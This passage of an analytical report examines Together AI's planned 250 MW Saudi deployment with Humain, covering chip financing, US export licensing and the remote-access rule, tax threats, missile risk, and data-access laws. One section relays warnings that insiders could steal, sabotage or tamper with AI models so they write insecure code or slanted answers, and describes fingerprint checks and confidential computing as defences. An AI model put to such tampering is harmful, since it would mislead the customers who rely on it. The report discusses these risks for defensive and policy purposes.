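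The chip loan is the more worrying of the two for Together AI. It covers chips for only 25 of the 250 MW, and Humain may want those chips for other customers. Chips for the remaining 225 MW would cost at least another $2.6 billion, and Humain has not announced how it will pay for them.

Infra can provide only part of it. The framework that Infra (2026) announced in January had a limit of $1.2 billion, of which about $533 million remains after the November loans. Even if Humain spent all of the remainder on chips at the same rate, it would have loans for about 70 MW.

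This doesn't prove that the project is late. Humain could borrow in the first half of 2027 to buy chips for late that year, and borrowing earlier would mean paying interest on money it didn't yet need. Nvidia has also brought in six large investment firms, including Apollo and BlackRock, to help its customers buy chips through financing vehicles worth more than $500 billion. Together AI's contract could also help Humain borrow. But if Humain still has no loan by the summer of 2027, that would be a clear sign of delay.

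### Humain's case for 2027

Amin mainly argues that Humain builds for customers it already has. He told Martin that "my entire capacity is sold before it's deployed", and that he could build faster but was matching construction to signed demand. Middle East AI News writes that every Humain cluster so far has opened with large customers in place. Building this way is sensible for a company that relies on borrowing, because it avoids empty buildings.

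Humain's claim that its capacity is sold out is weak evidence that it can deliver. Amin had already told Semafor in August 2025 that the company had sold all its capacity, including at sites it was still building. A 1.1 MW cluster is easy to sell, and signing a customer doesn't speed up the delivery of transformers. If all the capacity really is sold, Humain also has none to spare for Together AI when another site runs late.

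The stronger argument is that work was already under way when the deal became public. Al Moammar announced its larger contract in the week before Together AI appeared in Riyadh. It had also agreed to rent Humain space in its data centers, which could house the first 7,000 chips without new construction. Zawya reported that an earlier contract between Al Moammar and Humain, worth about $501 million, ran for only twelve months. That amount would pay for just over 50 MW at the larger contract's price per megawatt. Completing 50 MW in a year is realistic, since Nebius took slightly less time in New Jersey.

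The additional 200 MW is harder to deliver. Al Moammar will build it in phases across several data centers, and in late August it expected engineering and construction "to start soon", according to MENA Startup Digest's *Humain Expands Saudi AI Data Centre Project to 250MW With MIS Deal*. Teams can work on several buildings at once, so 200 MW need not take four times as long as 50 MW. But the enlarged contract is worth about seven times Al Moammar's 2025 revenue, so the company has to hire managers and subcontractors while Humain's other projects compete for the same people.

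Together AI will most likely have 50 to 150 MW by the end of 2027. It would have 50 MW if only the original Al Moammar project is ready, and up to 150 MW if Humain also finishes part of the extension or gives Together AI some of Riyadh and Dammam. Humain could deliver all 250 MW by then, but it would have to raise several billion dollars and build faster than it ever has. If the project slips by nine months, as Riyadh and Dammam did, Together AI would wait until the autumn of 2028 for the last chips, a delay nearly as long as New York's pause on large data centers could last.

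## What does the US government allow, and what could it still block?

By early December 2026, the US government had publicly approved the sale of up to 35,000 advanced Nvidia chips, or their equivalent, to Humain, but Together AI expects 120,000. The approval probably covers the first deliveries, but Humain will need more licenses for most of what it has promised for 2027. A rule that took effect in November also limits how much computing power the site can sell to Chinese companies. President Trump's threat to tax American companies that build data centers abroad is a smaller risk, because he gave no details and probably needs Congress to impose it.

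### How an AI chip gets to Saudi Arabia

The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) controls exports of advanced AI chips and the servers that contain them. It rates a chip by its total processing performance (TPP), which is how many trillion operations it performs per second multiplied by the bit length of the numbers involved. Nvidia's Blackwell Ultra performs 15,000 trillion operations per second on 4-bit numbers, so its TPP is 60,000. The strictest controls start at 4,800, and the Nvidia and AMD chips that Humain is installing are far above that.

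These controls also cover chips made outside the United States. Factories in Taiwan make most of Nvidia's chips, but BIS claims authority over the chips because the factories use American technology. A server that goes from Taiwan to Riyadh without passing through the United States can still need an American license. The November rule keeps this worldwide reach, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026).

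The US requires a license to ship advanced AI chips to Saudi Arabia because the country is in Country Group D:4, a list of countries that raise concerns about missile technology. American companies that want to use the chips there need a license too.

The company selling the hardware usually applies for the export license. For Humain's orders, that is Nvidia, AMD or a manufacturer that builds their chips into servers. The application names the buyer, the final user, the quantity and the purpose. Together AI neither sells nor imports the chips, so it would not normally apply, but BIS has reason to ask about a tenant that will control so much of the computing time.

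BIS consults the State, Defense and Energy Departments, which can object or ask for conditions. If the agencies approve the sale, the license sets a maximum quantity and the terms the buyer must meet. After delivery, Humain would still need permission to send the chips to another country, and sometimes to transfer them to another user inside Saudi Arabia.

Humain's approval depends on "rigorous security and reporting requirements", according to the Commerce Department's *Statement on UAE and Saudi Chip Exports*. The department did not publish the requirements. BIS was still discussing them with Humain when the department announced the approval, so they may not have been final.

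BIS is also responsible for checking that Humain complies. It can read the company's reports and send officers to inspect the site. But in recent years it has had only about a dozen officers stationed abroad, and they check every kind of controlled product. If BIS finds a violation, it can suspend or revoke the license without notice. It can stop further deliveries and cut off spare parts, but it can't remove chips from a Saudi building.

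### From Trump's Gulf tour to the first approval

In January 2025, the outgoing Biden administration issued the AI Diffusion Rule, which would have required licenses for advanced chips worldwide and capped imports by countries such as Saudi Arabia. The Trump administration announced on 13 May 2025 that it would not enforce the rule. Trump arrived in Riyadh the same day, on a tour that coincided with Humain's launch.

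Gizmodo's article on Together AI mentions the $600 billion package from that visit. The White House fact sheet of 13 May 2025 gives the same figure, but describes it as a Saudi commitment to invest in the United States, not as money for data centers in Saudi Arabia. The deals it lists add up to less than half of $600 billion, and the largest, at nearly $142 billion, is for weapons.

Data centers and AI make up a fairly small part of the package. DataVolt, Humain's partner on the Red Sea coast, planned to invest $20 billion in data centers and energy in the United States. DataVolt and American companies including Google, Oracle and AMD also planned to invest $80 billion in technology in both countries. Neither plan gave Humain permission to import chips.

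The permission came six months later. Crown Prince Mohammed bin Salman visited Washington on 18 November 2025, and the two governments signed a partnership on AI. The Commerce Department announced the approval the next day, as Pietsch (2025) reported in *Nvidia Chip Sales to G42, Humain Approved by Commerce Department*. G42, an AI company in the United Arab Emirates (UAE), received permission for the same number of chips.

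In a memo for the Middle East Institute, *US Authorizes Chips for the UAE, Saudi Arabia*, Soliman (2026) treats the sale as a central part of the administration's "Compute Diplomacy". The approval came a day after the crown prince's visit, which fits that description. Humain's next license may therefore depend as much on relations between the two governments as on its record with the first chips.

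### 35,000 chips approved, 120,000 promised

The 35,000 chips are for all of Humain's business, not only for Together AI. The table compares the approval with some of the company's plans, which may overlap.

| Plan | Chips | Compared with the approval |
|---|---|---|
| First batch for Together AI | 7,000 | 20% |
| October expansion with Nvidia | About 27,000 | 77% |
| Full allocation for Together AI | 120,000 | 3.4 times |
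| Three-year plan with Nvidia, partly in the United States | Up to 600,000 | 17 times |

The first batch is well within the approval's limit of 35,000 chips. But even if Humain gave Together AI all 35,000, the partners would have less than 30% of the promised number. At the forecast sales of about $41,700 per chip each year, those chips would bring in about $1.5 billion annually instead of $5 billion.

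The real gap may be larger, because the Commerce Department approved the "equivalent" of 35,000 GB300 chips, which use Blackwell Ultra, and has not explained how it counts other chips. If it counts by computing power, newer chips would use up the allowance faster. A Vera Rubin performs up to about 50,000 trillion 4-bit operations a second, so each one would count as more than three GB300s.

On that basis, the October expansion alone would exceed the approval, because its roughly 6,000 B300s and 21,000 Vera Rubins would count as about 76,000 GB300s. The 75,000 Vera Rubins that Together AI's 250 MW could power would count as 250,000, or seven times the approval. If the department counts chips instead, the October expansion would fit within the approval, but the 75,000 Vera Rubins would still far exceed it.

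No later approval for Humain had become public by early December 2026. This is only moderate evidence that BIS granted none, since it keeps individual license applications confidential. But the Commerce Department announced the first approval itself, and both governments would have reason to publicize a bigger one.

Humain has probably not needed a second approval yet, because its Nvidia cloud has room for only about 480 chips. Its AMD cluster is already running, so at least some controlled hardware has made it through the whole process. The limit would start to matter in 2027, when Humain is supposed to install most of Together AI's chips.

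The simplest way to close the gap is a larger approval for Humain, perhaps after another meeting between the two governments. Nvidia could also apply to ship chips for Together AI's use, which might be easier because the user would be an American company. The administration has favored American companies elsewhere. Its November rule added a license requirement for chips going to Malaysia, Brazil and three other countries, but exempted shipments to American-owned companies there if the exporter reports them.

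Humain could also seek advance approval for a whole data center, which would let it receive chips without a separate license for each shipment. BIS created this option for trusted foreign sites in a 2024 rule titled *Expansion of Validated End User Authorization*. There is no public sign that Humain has this approval.

The most generous option would be to give Saudi Arabia the treatment that the UAE received in July 2026. BIS moved the UAE into a group made up mostly of NATO members and other close allies, as Freifeld (2026) reported in *US makes it easier to export Nvidia AI chips and military equipment*. Saudi Arabia is not in that group. The UAE government, G42 and other approved companies can now receive advanced chips without a license, as can the local operations of American companies including Amazon, Microsoft and OpenAI.

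The Commerce Department justified the change partly by the UAE's help during the American and Israeli strikes on Iran. It also mentioned that the UAE has invested more than $1 trillion in the United States. Saudi Arabia could make a similar case about investment, but the UAE is the only member of the group outside the international export control agreements. A second exception would be easier to justify than the first, though the administration has not proposed one.

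### The November rule on remote access

Until November 2026, a Chinese company that could not import an Nvidia chip could usually rent one in another country. BIS decided in 2009 that providing computing power over the internet was not an export, and confirmed this in 2014, according to the law firm Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). Renting out a chip therefore did not require a license, even if selling it to the same customer did.

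The new rule took effect on 19 November. The Treasury and the National Security Council wrote it and directed BIS to issue it, according to the agency's announcement, *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026). "Super intelligence" is the administration's official term for AI. The National Security Council's role suggests that the White House supports the rule, not just the Commerce Department.

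BIS now requires a license when a data center provides significant computing power to companies headquartered in China, Macau or other countries under a US arms embargo. The rule also covers those companies' subsidiaries elsewhere, such as a Singapore subsidiary of a Shenzhen company. BIS will judge each application individually. It exempts commercial recommendation systems, so a Chinese online shop could still use Saudi chips to suggest products.

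BIS sets the limit at a combined TPP of 12 million, according to Morrison Foerster. That equals 200 Blackwell Ultra chips, or one in every 600 of the chips promised to Together AI. At Together AI's lowest reserved price for a B300, a customer could rent that many for about $17 million a year. The rule therefore allows small Chinese customers but not a Chinese laboratory training a large model.

Shipping the chips to Saudi Arabia already required a license. The more important change for Humain is that the new rule, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), also covers how its data centers use the chips after they arrive. If a site begins to supply Chinese companies above the limit, the owner, the operator or whoever transfers the computing power needs a license. Humain owns the chips and Together AI knows the customers, so the two companies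 have to agree on who does the checking.

Suppose a startup in Singapore wants to rent 150 Blackwell Ultras in Saudi Arabia. Together AI would first have to find out who owns the startup. If the parent company is in Shenzhen, the rental counts as 9 million TPP, which is under the limit. But if another Chinese-owned customer is renting 100 of the same chips at the same site, the total is 15 million TPP. A cautious operator would add the two rentals together and either refuse the second customer or apply for a license.

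The calculation may have to include other sites, because BIS counts "linked" data centers together. These are data centers that share work and data over a network as if they were one facility. Together AI wants to offer Saudi chips through the same platform as its other capacity, so it could have trouble arguing that its sites are separate. Morrison Foerster advises companies with several sites to consider keeping the computers they use for Chinese customers apart from the rest.

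Selling tokens complicates the count further. A rental of 200 chips is easy to count, but a customer who buys tokens shares chips with many others and may use thousands of them for a fraction of a second each. Together AI could convert such a customer's use into an average number of chips, but it would have to persuade BIS to accept that method.

The rule also covers indirect access through resellers. If a company in Dubai rents chips from Together AI and rents them on to a Chinese laboratory, the rule covers the laboratory's use. Export law treats awareness that something is highly probable as knowledge of it, so Together AI couldn't protect itself by not asking who the final user is.

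Data centers that were already supplying Chinese companies above the limit have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to obtain a license. Otherwise they "face future export restrictions", which could cost Humain much more than the Chinese business is worth. BIS also warns that it may punish countries that tolerate evasion, for example with import restrictions or tighter chip controls. One careless operator could therefore endanger chip supplies for all of Saudi Arabia, which gives Saudi officials a reason to police Humain's customers.

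The details could still change, as BIS is accepting comments until 19 January 2027. Morrison Foerster says the limit and the method of combining sites are important topics for comment. The firm also says some of the agency's claims about the legality of earlier remote access are contestable. Companies that relied on the 2009 opinion would have good reason to dispute them.

The rule probably won't hurt Together AI much, since its best-known customers are American. It would hurt more if some of the Saudi chips sat idle, because Chinese companies want more advanced chips than they can legally buy and would otherwise be obvious customers.

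### Chinese customers and Chinese models

Together AI hosts Chinese open-weight models such as Moonshot AI's Kimi K3, but the rule depends on who receives the computing power, not on who trained the model. A German bank can run Kimi K3 on Saudi chips without counting towards the limit, while a Chinese bank counts even if it runs an American model.

The rule covers computing power supplied "to or for" a Chinese company, so it would apply if Moonshot rented Saudi chips to train its next model. It would probably also apply if Moonshot paid Together AI to answer requests from Moonshot's own users. But once Moonshot has published a model, Together AI can download it and use it to serve other customers without supplying Moonshot with computing power.

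The rule could still affect this part of the business indirectly. It is meant to make it harder for Chinese companies to train advanced models on American chips. If it works, Chinese labs may release new open-weight models less often or fall further behind, and Together AI would have less to offer customers who want an alternative to proprietary models. American or European developers could fill some of the gap.

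### Chip controls in the defense bill

Congress could add more restrictions. As of 3 December, it was considering stricter chip controls for the annual defense bill, and lawmakers were seeking Trump's approval, The Washington Sun reported. Because Congress passes a defense bill every year, members often use it for proposals that might not pass separately, though many are dropped. In December 2025, Congress left the GAIN AI Act out of the defense bill. The act would have made chipmakers offer their products to American buyers before exporting them to China and other embargoed countries.

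A requirement to verify where exported chips are would add some work but wouldn't change the number of chips Humain could get. A rule that put American buyers first could delay Humain's orders if it covered Saudi Arabia, because American cloud companies want so many of the same chips. Together AI is an American company, but that might not help if Humain is the buyer.

Pressure from Congress will probably increase in January, when the Democrats take control after winning the midterms. Senator Elizabeth Warren, the senior Democrat on the Senate committee that oversees export controls, has attacked the UAE's new privileges, citing "reported concerns about the diversion of sensitive technology to China", according to Freifeld. She was talking about G42, but a request to give Humain more than three times as many chips would raise many of the same questions.

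### Trump's "tremendous tax"

On 20 November 2026, Trump told reporters that the United States would not allow companies to build data centers in other countries. But in his next sentence he said that "they can, but we're going to put a tremendous tax on them", according to Rainey (2026), in *Trump Defends Data Centers, Threatens to Tax Companies That Build Them*.

Trump did not give a rate or a starting date, or say what the government would tax. He said he had not yet told his own officials about the plan, according to ABC News' *Trump says he plans to penalize companies that build data centers* (2026). He justified the plan by saying "China will take all of them", meaning data centers in other countries. He also repeated his advice that American communities should accept data centers in return for money.

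The legal basis is just as unclear. Only Congress can impose federal taxes, and Trump did not say whether he would ask it to, as Bragg (2026) noted in *Trump floats major tax on U.S. companies constructing data centers overseas*. Congress already taxes American companies on foreign income and could raise the rate on income from computing. But the Democrats who will control Congress from January have little reason to pass a tax that would push more data centers into American towns.

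Trump could try to use export licenses instead. In August 2025, Nvidia and AMD agreed to give the government 15% of their revenue from certain chips sold to China in return for licenses. The administration could demand a similar payment for chips going to Saudi Arabia without waiting for Congress. Chip companies could challenge the demand in court, because the Constitution forbids taxes on exports, but they may prefer to pay because they depend on the agency that issues the licenses for future approvals.

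Most responses were skeptical or concerned about uncertainty. Ina Fried of Axios, whose comment Bragg includes, pointed out that American companies often need data centers abroad for reliability, speed and compliance with laws on where data must stay. MEED's *Trump tax threat clouds Gulf data centre outlook* (2026) describes a new policy risk for $153 billion of planned projects in the region.

Essaid (2026) was more optimistic, suggesting in *Trump's threat on AI data centres could be an opportunity* that uncertainty about American policy could give Gulf technology companies an advantage. Humain might benefit if a tax discouraged American competitors from building data centers nearby. But it would still need American chips, and its plans rely heavily on American customers.

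No order, bill or detailed proposal had followed by 5 December, so the threat is weak evidence of what the government will do. It could still make lenders more cautious.

### Would the tax reach Together AI?

Taken literally, Trump's threat probably wouldn't affect Together AI. He spoke of companies that build data centers abroad, and here Humain is doing the building and paying for it. Together AI would therefore owe almost nothing under a tax on construction costs, and the US government can't easily tax a Saudi state company for building in Saudi Arabia.

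A hypothetical 10% tax on sales from foreign data centers would cost $500 million a year if it applied to all of the expected $5 billion. If it applied only to Together AI's share of the revenue, and that share were 40%, it would cost $200 million.

The seller would pay a charge on exported chips first, but would probably pass most of it on to Humain through higher prices. A 15% charge on $2.9 billion of chips would add about $435 million, or $3,600 per chip, about one month of the sales the partners expect from each chip. The added cost probably would not stop the project.

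A tax only on companies that own data centers abroad would also be easy to avoid. Any American company could ask a local partner to build the data center and then rent it from them. If the administration wanted to keep computing in the United States, it would have to tax rented capacity too, which would make Together AI an obvious target.

### The administration's support for Gulf projects

The threat contradicts much of what the administration has done. When the Commerce Department approved Humain's chips, it promised to keep supporting exports of American AI technology to Saudi Arabia and the UAE. Eight months later, it dropped license requirements for American companies operating in the UAE, which makes it easier for them to run data centers there. Four days before Trump's remarks, BIS filed the new rule on remote access, which regulates foreign data centers on the assumption that they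 will keep using American chips.

Since the threat, the administration may also have agreed to let Qatar import up to 300,000 AI chips through 2028, including 200,000 for data centers run by American companies. These numbers come from *Qatar's 300,000 AI Chips* (2026), by the digital agency iFynx, and no stronger source confirms them. If they are right, the government is still encouraging American companies to run data centers in the Gulf, and Qatar's allowance is much larger than the one announced for Humain.

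The two positions would be compatible if the administration welcomed sales of American chips to Gulf companies but discouraged American companies from spending their own money there. The Together AI deal would fit that policy well, since Saudi Arabia pays for American hardware and an American company earns part of the revenue. But Trump did not make this distinction, and his stated fear that China would take foreign data centers applies at least as much to one that a foreign state owns.

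The administration's record suggests that Humain will get more chips, and that record is a better guide than one remark at a press conference. The number and timing are much less certain. The first approval came six months after Trump's visit to Riyadh. If the next one also takes six months and the process starts in January 2027, Humain would get permission in July and have less than half a year to install most of Together AI's chips on schedule.

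## How safe are the chips, models and data in Saudi Arabia?

Missiles and drones are the biggest danger to the chips. Iran damaged three Amazon data centers in neighboring countries in March 2026, and the Houthis, the Iran-backed movement that controls much of Yemen, were firing missiles at Saudi cities that autumn. Model theft matters less, because anyone can download most of the models Together AI runs. Customers' prompts and private models are more exposed, since both the Saudi and American governments could demand them. In November, Together AI disclosed that an intruder had copied some customers' prompts, though the leak had no known link to Saudi Arabia.

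### The strikes on Amazon's data centers

The war began in February 2026 with American and Israeli airstrikes on Iran. On 1 March, Iranian drones hit two of Amazon's AWS data centers in the UAE, and another drone landed near a third in Bahrain. AWS said the strikes damaged the buildings and cut their power, and that firefighting caused water damage (Fortune, 2026).

The damage disrupted a dozen core cloud services, and AWS advised customers to move their work to other regions, according to Gulf Daily News' *Amazon cloud unit's data centres in Bahrain, UAE damaged in drone strikes*. Abu Dhabi Commercial Bank's app also stopped working, though the bank didn't directly blame the AWS outage. More than six months later, AWS still listed its services in the region as disrupted.

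Ordinary backups failed because the strikes hit several sites at once. Cloud companies divide each region into availability zones, which are separate data centers that can take over from one another after a fire or power cut. The UAE region lost two of its three zones, according to TeleGeography's *War in the Middle East, Damaged Data Centers, and Cloud Disruptions*. A customer with data in one of those two zones and its only backup in the other would have lost access to both copies.

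Iranian state media claimed that the Revolutionary Guard, part of Iran's armed forces, had targeted the Bahrain site because it supported American military and intelligence operations. Responsible Statecraft's *Why Gulf data centers became deliberate targets in Iran War* (2026) likewise blames the US government for making commercial data centers serve its military. If military use was the main reason for the attack, a site without military customers might be safer, although the Guard's later threats were much broader.

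The Guard published a list of 29 technology targets in Bahrain, Qatar and the UAE, some linked to Microsoft, Google and Nvidia, according to *Cheap Drones Complicate the Gulf’s AI Boom* (2026). None was in Saudi Arabia. But in March the Guard also declared the Middle Eastern operations of 18 American technology companies legitimate targets, including those of Cisco, Humain's joint-venture partner.

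Some investors stopped building, including Pure Data Centre Group, a London developer that paused its Middle East investments after a missile or drone damaged one of its facilities, according to *Drone Strikes on Data Centers Spook Big Tech, Halting Middle East Projects* (2026). In *The Impact of the Iran War on the Gulf’s Grand AI Plans*, Soliman (2026) accepts that Iran wanted to cause such hesitation but argues that Iran failed. Together AI signed with Humain five months after the strikes, which supports Soliman's view.

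### The redesign of Stargate UAE

The UAE is changing its largest AI project because of the attacks. G42 is building a 5 GW campus in Abu Dhabi with American partners including OpenAI and Oracle. Its first phase, a 1 GW cluster called Stargate UAE, costs $30 billion, and the first 200 MW was due in 2026. In April, Iran's armed forces released a video that threatened the project and showed a map of its supposed location. Two people confirmed to Reuters that the project is near Al Dhafra Air Base, which hosts American troops.

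In September, Reuters reported that the UAE's full AI data center project would probably become a network of sites across the country (The Straits Times, *UAE revises AI data center plan after Iranian attacks, sources say*, 2026). Builders are expected to finish the first phase on the original site, with extra protection. Officials were considering underground halls, blast-resistant concrete and backup cooling, and might put the most sensitive military data inside mountains. The new design includes interceptors and electronic jamming against drones.

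The change of plan was likely but not final. Reuters couldn't determine how close officials were to settling the design or how much the changes would cost. G42 said work was progressing as planned and that it continuously reviewed the details.

Splitting a campus into separate sites limits how much one missile can destroy, but it creates more sites to defend. This works better for inference than for training, because separate sites can handle different customers' requests with little communication between them, while chips training one large model have to exchange data constantly. Together AI's business could therefore be spread out more easily than an AI lab's training cluster.

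Humain gives a similar answer about physical risk. Amin is relying on the spread of the company's plots of land, according to Digitimes. But Humain's planned campus at Al-Saad would be almost as large as the 26-square-kilometer one that the UAE is reconsidering. Together AI's 250 MW may be more spread out if it comes from the contract that Al Moammar will carry out in several data centers.

### Missiles over Riyadh and Dammam

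Saudi Arabia came under heavier attack after Together AI signed. On 13 October, a ballistic missile hit Aramco's headquarters complex in Dhahran and damaged the top three floors, according to Reuters sources cited in The Straits Times' *Saudi Aramco administrative building attacked, limited fire reported* (2026). Saudi authorities confirmed a limited fire and said nobody was hurt there. Air defenses intercepted other missiles and drones over Riyadh and the south, and the interceptions injured several people in the capital, according to Arab News' *Several injured in Riyadh from Houthi missiles interceptions, Saudi Aramco building targeted* (2026).

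Later that month, an attack on Dammam's airport killed two people and injured eight. The Houthis also claimed strikes on the defense ministry in Riyadh and Aramco sites in Yanbu, but Saudi Arabia did not confirm them, according to Ynetnews' *Houthis claim strikes on Saudi defense ministry and Aramco* (2026). On 2 November, the Houthis said they had targeted the airport again, as The New Indian Express' *Houthis say targeted Saudi Arabia's Dammam airport* (2026) reported.

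These attacks came close to Humain's projects. Humain is building its first two large sites in Riyadh and Dammam. Dammam is in the same urban area as Dhahran and about 250 km from the Iranian coast. No strike on a Humain data center is publicly known. bankingnews.gr's *Fierce revenge* (2026) claims that the Houthis hit Google sites in Saudi Arabia, but no stronger source confirms it.

Saudi ownership probably offers Humain little protection. Iran's security chief threatened "US-owned" data centers if the war resumed, according to CircleID's *Iran Threatens US-Owned Data Centers in the Middle East if War Resumes*. Humain is a Saudi state company, but its site would have American chips and an American tenant. The Houthis also already attack Saudi state property, and Aramco, the state oil company, owns 49% of Humain.

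Saudi Arabia has years of experience shooting down missiles and drones, and its defenses intercepted some in October. But a missile also hit the headquarters of Aramco, one of the kingdom's most important companies. Data centers are difficult to protect because an attacker can stop a whole cluster by damaging its transformers, generators or cooling equipment, without hitting the chips. If a replacement transformer took as long to arrive as Introl estimates for the United States, a site without a spare could wait more than two years.

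Damage to undersea cables could also cut off foreign customers while leaving the chips intact. *Inside America's $2 trillion digital footprint in West Asia* (2026), from the Iranian state outlet Press TV, lists cables among the possible targets in a new war. Cable cuts near Jeddah in September 2025 slowed some of Microsoft's cloud traffic, even though other routes were available.

### Who would pay for the damage

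Humain would bear most of the cost of destroyed equipment, since it owns the building and chips. A complete outage would cost the partners about $417 million a month in sales at the forecast rate, and Together AI would lose its share of that. The software and open-weight models are easy to copy, but moving the work elsewhere would be difficult because the Saudi project would make up two-thirds of Together AI's total capacity and the company's other chips would already be serving customers.

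Insurance could reduce the loss. Ordinary property policies usually exclude war, so owners buy separate coverage whose price can rise quickly during a conflict. The war has sharply raised the cost of insuring investments in the Gulf, according to bankingnews.gr, but the site is sensational and its claim is only weak evidence about Humain.

The building and chips for Together AI's project would cost at least $5.2 billion. War insurance at 1.5% of that value would cost $78 million a year, slightly more than the project saves by using cheap Saudi electricity. The partners could afford the insurance if sales reached $5 billion, but lenders might refuse to finance the chips if no insurer would cover them.

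The attacks could delay the project without damaging it. In October, the US government ordered nonessential personnel to leave Saudi Arabia. If equipment makers also withdrew staff, Humain could have trouble getting foreign specialists to install and test large clusters in 2027. Such a delay is considerably more likely than a direct hit on Together AI's building, because Saudi Arabia has thousands of other targets.

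### Stolen chips and the Brookings warning

Before the war, much of the American debate over Gulf data centers was about China. Critics worried that China might gain "backdoor" access to advanced chips and data, according to The Cipher Brief. Smugglers could take the chips out of Saudi Arabia, or a Chinese company could use them over the internet. License conditions and the November rule on remote access are meant to prevent this.

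Some chips are easier to smuggle than others. *The national security implications of building frontier AI data centers overseas* (Brookings, 2026) notes that a single Nvidia H100 is portable enough to smuggle, while Cerebras' dinner-plate-sized chip is much harder to steal. Humain's newest Nvidia systems are also hard to move, because dozens of chips can share one liquid-cooled rack that weighs more than a tonne.

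The best opportunity to divert chips would be before they are installed. After that, Together AI would probably notice if any went missing, because it sells time on them. Its presence should therefore make large-scale smuggling harder than at a site where only Humain tracked the chips.

Brookings is more concerned about what runs on the chips. A facility for the most advanced AI models concentrates valuable software and research in one place. Spies or dishonest employees could steal a model's parameters, sabotage the computers, or secretly watch and manipulate the AI systems running there. Brookings warns that rivals such as China could then catch up with US technology faster, and that critical services could come to depend on AI systems that someone had tampered with.

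Gizmodo quotes this warning in its article on Together AI and connects it to building in Saudi Arabia during a regional conflict. But the passage in the Brookings paper is about theft, sabotage and spying at overseas facilities in general, and the paper discusses physical attack separately. The paper mentions the Saudi and Emirati agreements, but it says how serious each risk is depends on who operates a site, what work it does and how closely the host country's interests match America's.

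Brookings published the paper to define the problem before nine months of further research, so it doesn't estimate how likely any of these risks is. It also says that none of them necessarily rules out building abroad. The paper is a useful list of risks, but it isn't evidence that a Saudi site would be riskier than one in another country.

Brookings also warns, more relevantly for Together AI, that relying on a foreign data center gives the host government leverage over a company, because moving is slow and expensive. Saudi Arabia would have a lot of leverage over Together AI, with two-thirds of the company's capacity there, but very little over American AI as a whole. The 250 MW is less than 1% of the capacity that SemiAnalysis expected to open in the United States in 2027 alone.

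Others think the security risks are manageable. CNAS (2025), another Washington think tank, recommended that the United States keep developing secure data centers with Saudi Arabia and the UAE, with safeguards that preserve the US lead in computing power. The administration is taking the same approach, but its success depends on the unpublished license conditions.

### Public models and private ones

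Theft is hardly a concern for open-weight models. A spy who copied Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 from a computer in Riyadh would get files that are already free to download. Theft of a proprietary model is more serious because its parameters may have cost billions of dollars to develop, and a single copy would let a rival run it.

Tampering is still a risk with an open-weight model. Someone with access to the machines could replace it with a version that writes insecure code or gives slanted answers on certain subjects. Together AI can detect a simple swap by comparing a digital fingerprint of the model's files with that of the published version. Changing even one number in the model would change the fingerprint. But this check wouldn't detect an attack on the software that runs the model, or changes made to answers as they leave the data center.

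Customers' own material needs more protection. The changes that fine-tuning makes to a public model sometimes fit in a file smaller than a film download. If a bank fine-tuned a model on years of its fraud investigations, a thief who stole the changes could combine them with the public model and study how the bank detects fraud. Prompts can be just as sensitive, since they may include source code, medical records or passwords.

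Encryption protects models and data on disks and in network cables, but ordinary chips have to decrypt them for processing. Recent Nvidia chips offer confidential computing, which keeps data encrypted in parts of the system that an administrator could otherwise read. Customers can also verify that a chip is running in this mode. This would make it much harder for Humain to spy on customers, but researchers have defeated some such systems by attaching equipment to the machines, and Humain's staff would have the physical access this requires.

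Sharing a building with other companies adds another risk. According to Lawfare, companies with sensitive AI systems should at least know who else uses the building, and those that choose a site only for its price may lose more from stolen secrets than they save. Together AI's first Saudi chips will probably go into a building that Humain or Al Moammar already uses for other customers. American regulators can set security standards for data centers at home, but they have fewer tools abroad.

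State hackers have good reason to target the data center. *Accelerating AI Data Center Security*, a report from the policy institute IAPS, describes AI data centers as tempting targets for China and Russia wherever they are. In Saudi Arabia, another government's company also controls physical access to the site.

### Which government can demand the data

The Saudi and US governments can both demand customers' data. Saudi authorities can most easily get it from Humain, because they have direct power over the company and its machines, while the US can most easily get it from Together AI, which American courts have power over.

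Saudi Arabia's Personal Data Protection Law, which the authorities have fully enforced since September 2024, limits what companies may do with information about individuals. It offers much less protection from the state, because a company may disclose personal data when a public body requests it for security purposes or to meet a judicial requirement. The law also doesn't cover information that isn't about people, such as a customer's source code or a private model's parameters.

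In April 2025, Saudi Arabia's communications regulator published a draft Global AI Hub Law that would let other countries' laws apply inside certain Saudi data centers, often called data embassies. One type would hold a foreign government's own data. Another would let a commercial provider host customers' data under the law of an approved foreign country. For example, if Germany were approved, a German company's data could be stored in Riyadh under German law.

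Before relying on the exemption, Together AI's customers would need the draft to become law and confirmation that it covers their data at this site. Even then, the exemption would depend on Saudi security agencies respecting it, because they could still get to the machines.

Under the CLOUD Act of 2018, an American provider has to hand over data in its "possession, custody, or control", even if it stores the data abroad. Investigators would normally need a warrant from an American judge to get a customer's prompts. Together AI probably couldn't refuse just because the data was in Riyadh. It might argue that Humain controlled the data, but that would be hard if Together AI's own engineers could read it.

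The US Stored Communications Act also generally prevents American cloud providers from giving the content of customers' communications directly to a foreign government, unless the two countries have a special agreement. If a Saudi court ordered Together AI to hand over prompts, the company might have to break one country's law to obey the other's.

Saudi officials could avoid this conflict by sending the order to Humain. How much data they would get depends on technical details such as who holds the encryption keys and who has administrator access, which the unpublished contract may settle. If Together AI kept the keys and used confidential computing, Humain might have only encrypted files to hand over. If Humain's staff administered the machines, they could probably copy a prompt while the model was answering it.

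### The human-rights objection

Human-rights groups object to cloud computing in Saudi Arabia because the state has used online data against its critics. In 2022 a San Francisco jury convicted Ahmad Abouammo, a former Twitter manager, of acting as a Saudi agent. American prosecutors accused a second employee, who had left for Saudi Arabia, of looking up thousands of users' accounts. The same year, a Saudi court sentenced Salma al-Shehab, a doctoral student, to 34 years in prison over her Twitter posts. Courts later reduced the sentence, and she was released in 2025.

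The Twitter case is strong evidence that Saudi officials wanted data about critics and would break foreign law to get it. It also shows that keeping data in California doesn't fully protect it, since the agents worked at Twitter's own offices. But moving data to Riyadh makes this kind of surveillance easier, because a Saudi agency can order a state company to hand over data instead of recruiting an employee abroad, which is risky and slow.

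In 2021, dozens of groups, including Human Rights Watch and Access Now, called on Google to halt its planned cloud region in Saudi Arabia until it could show how it would protect users. Google said it had commissioned an independent human-rights assessment and acted on the findings. It didn't publish the assessment or explain what it had changed, so outsiders couldn't check this. Google opened the region in 2023.

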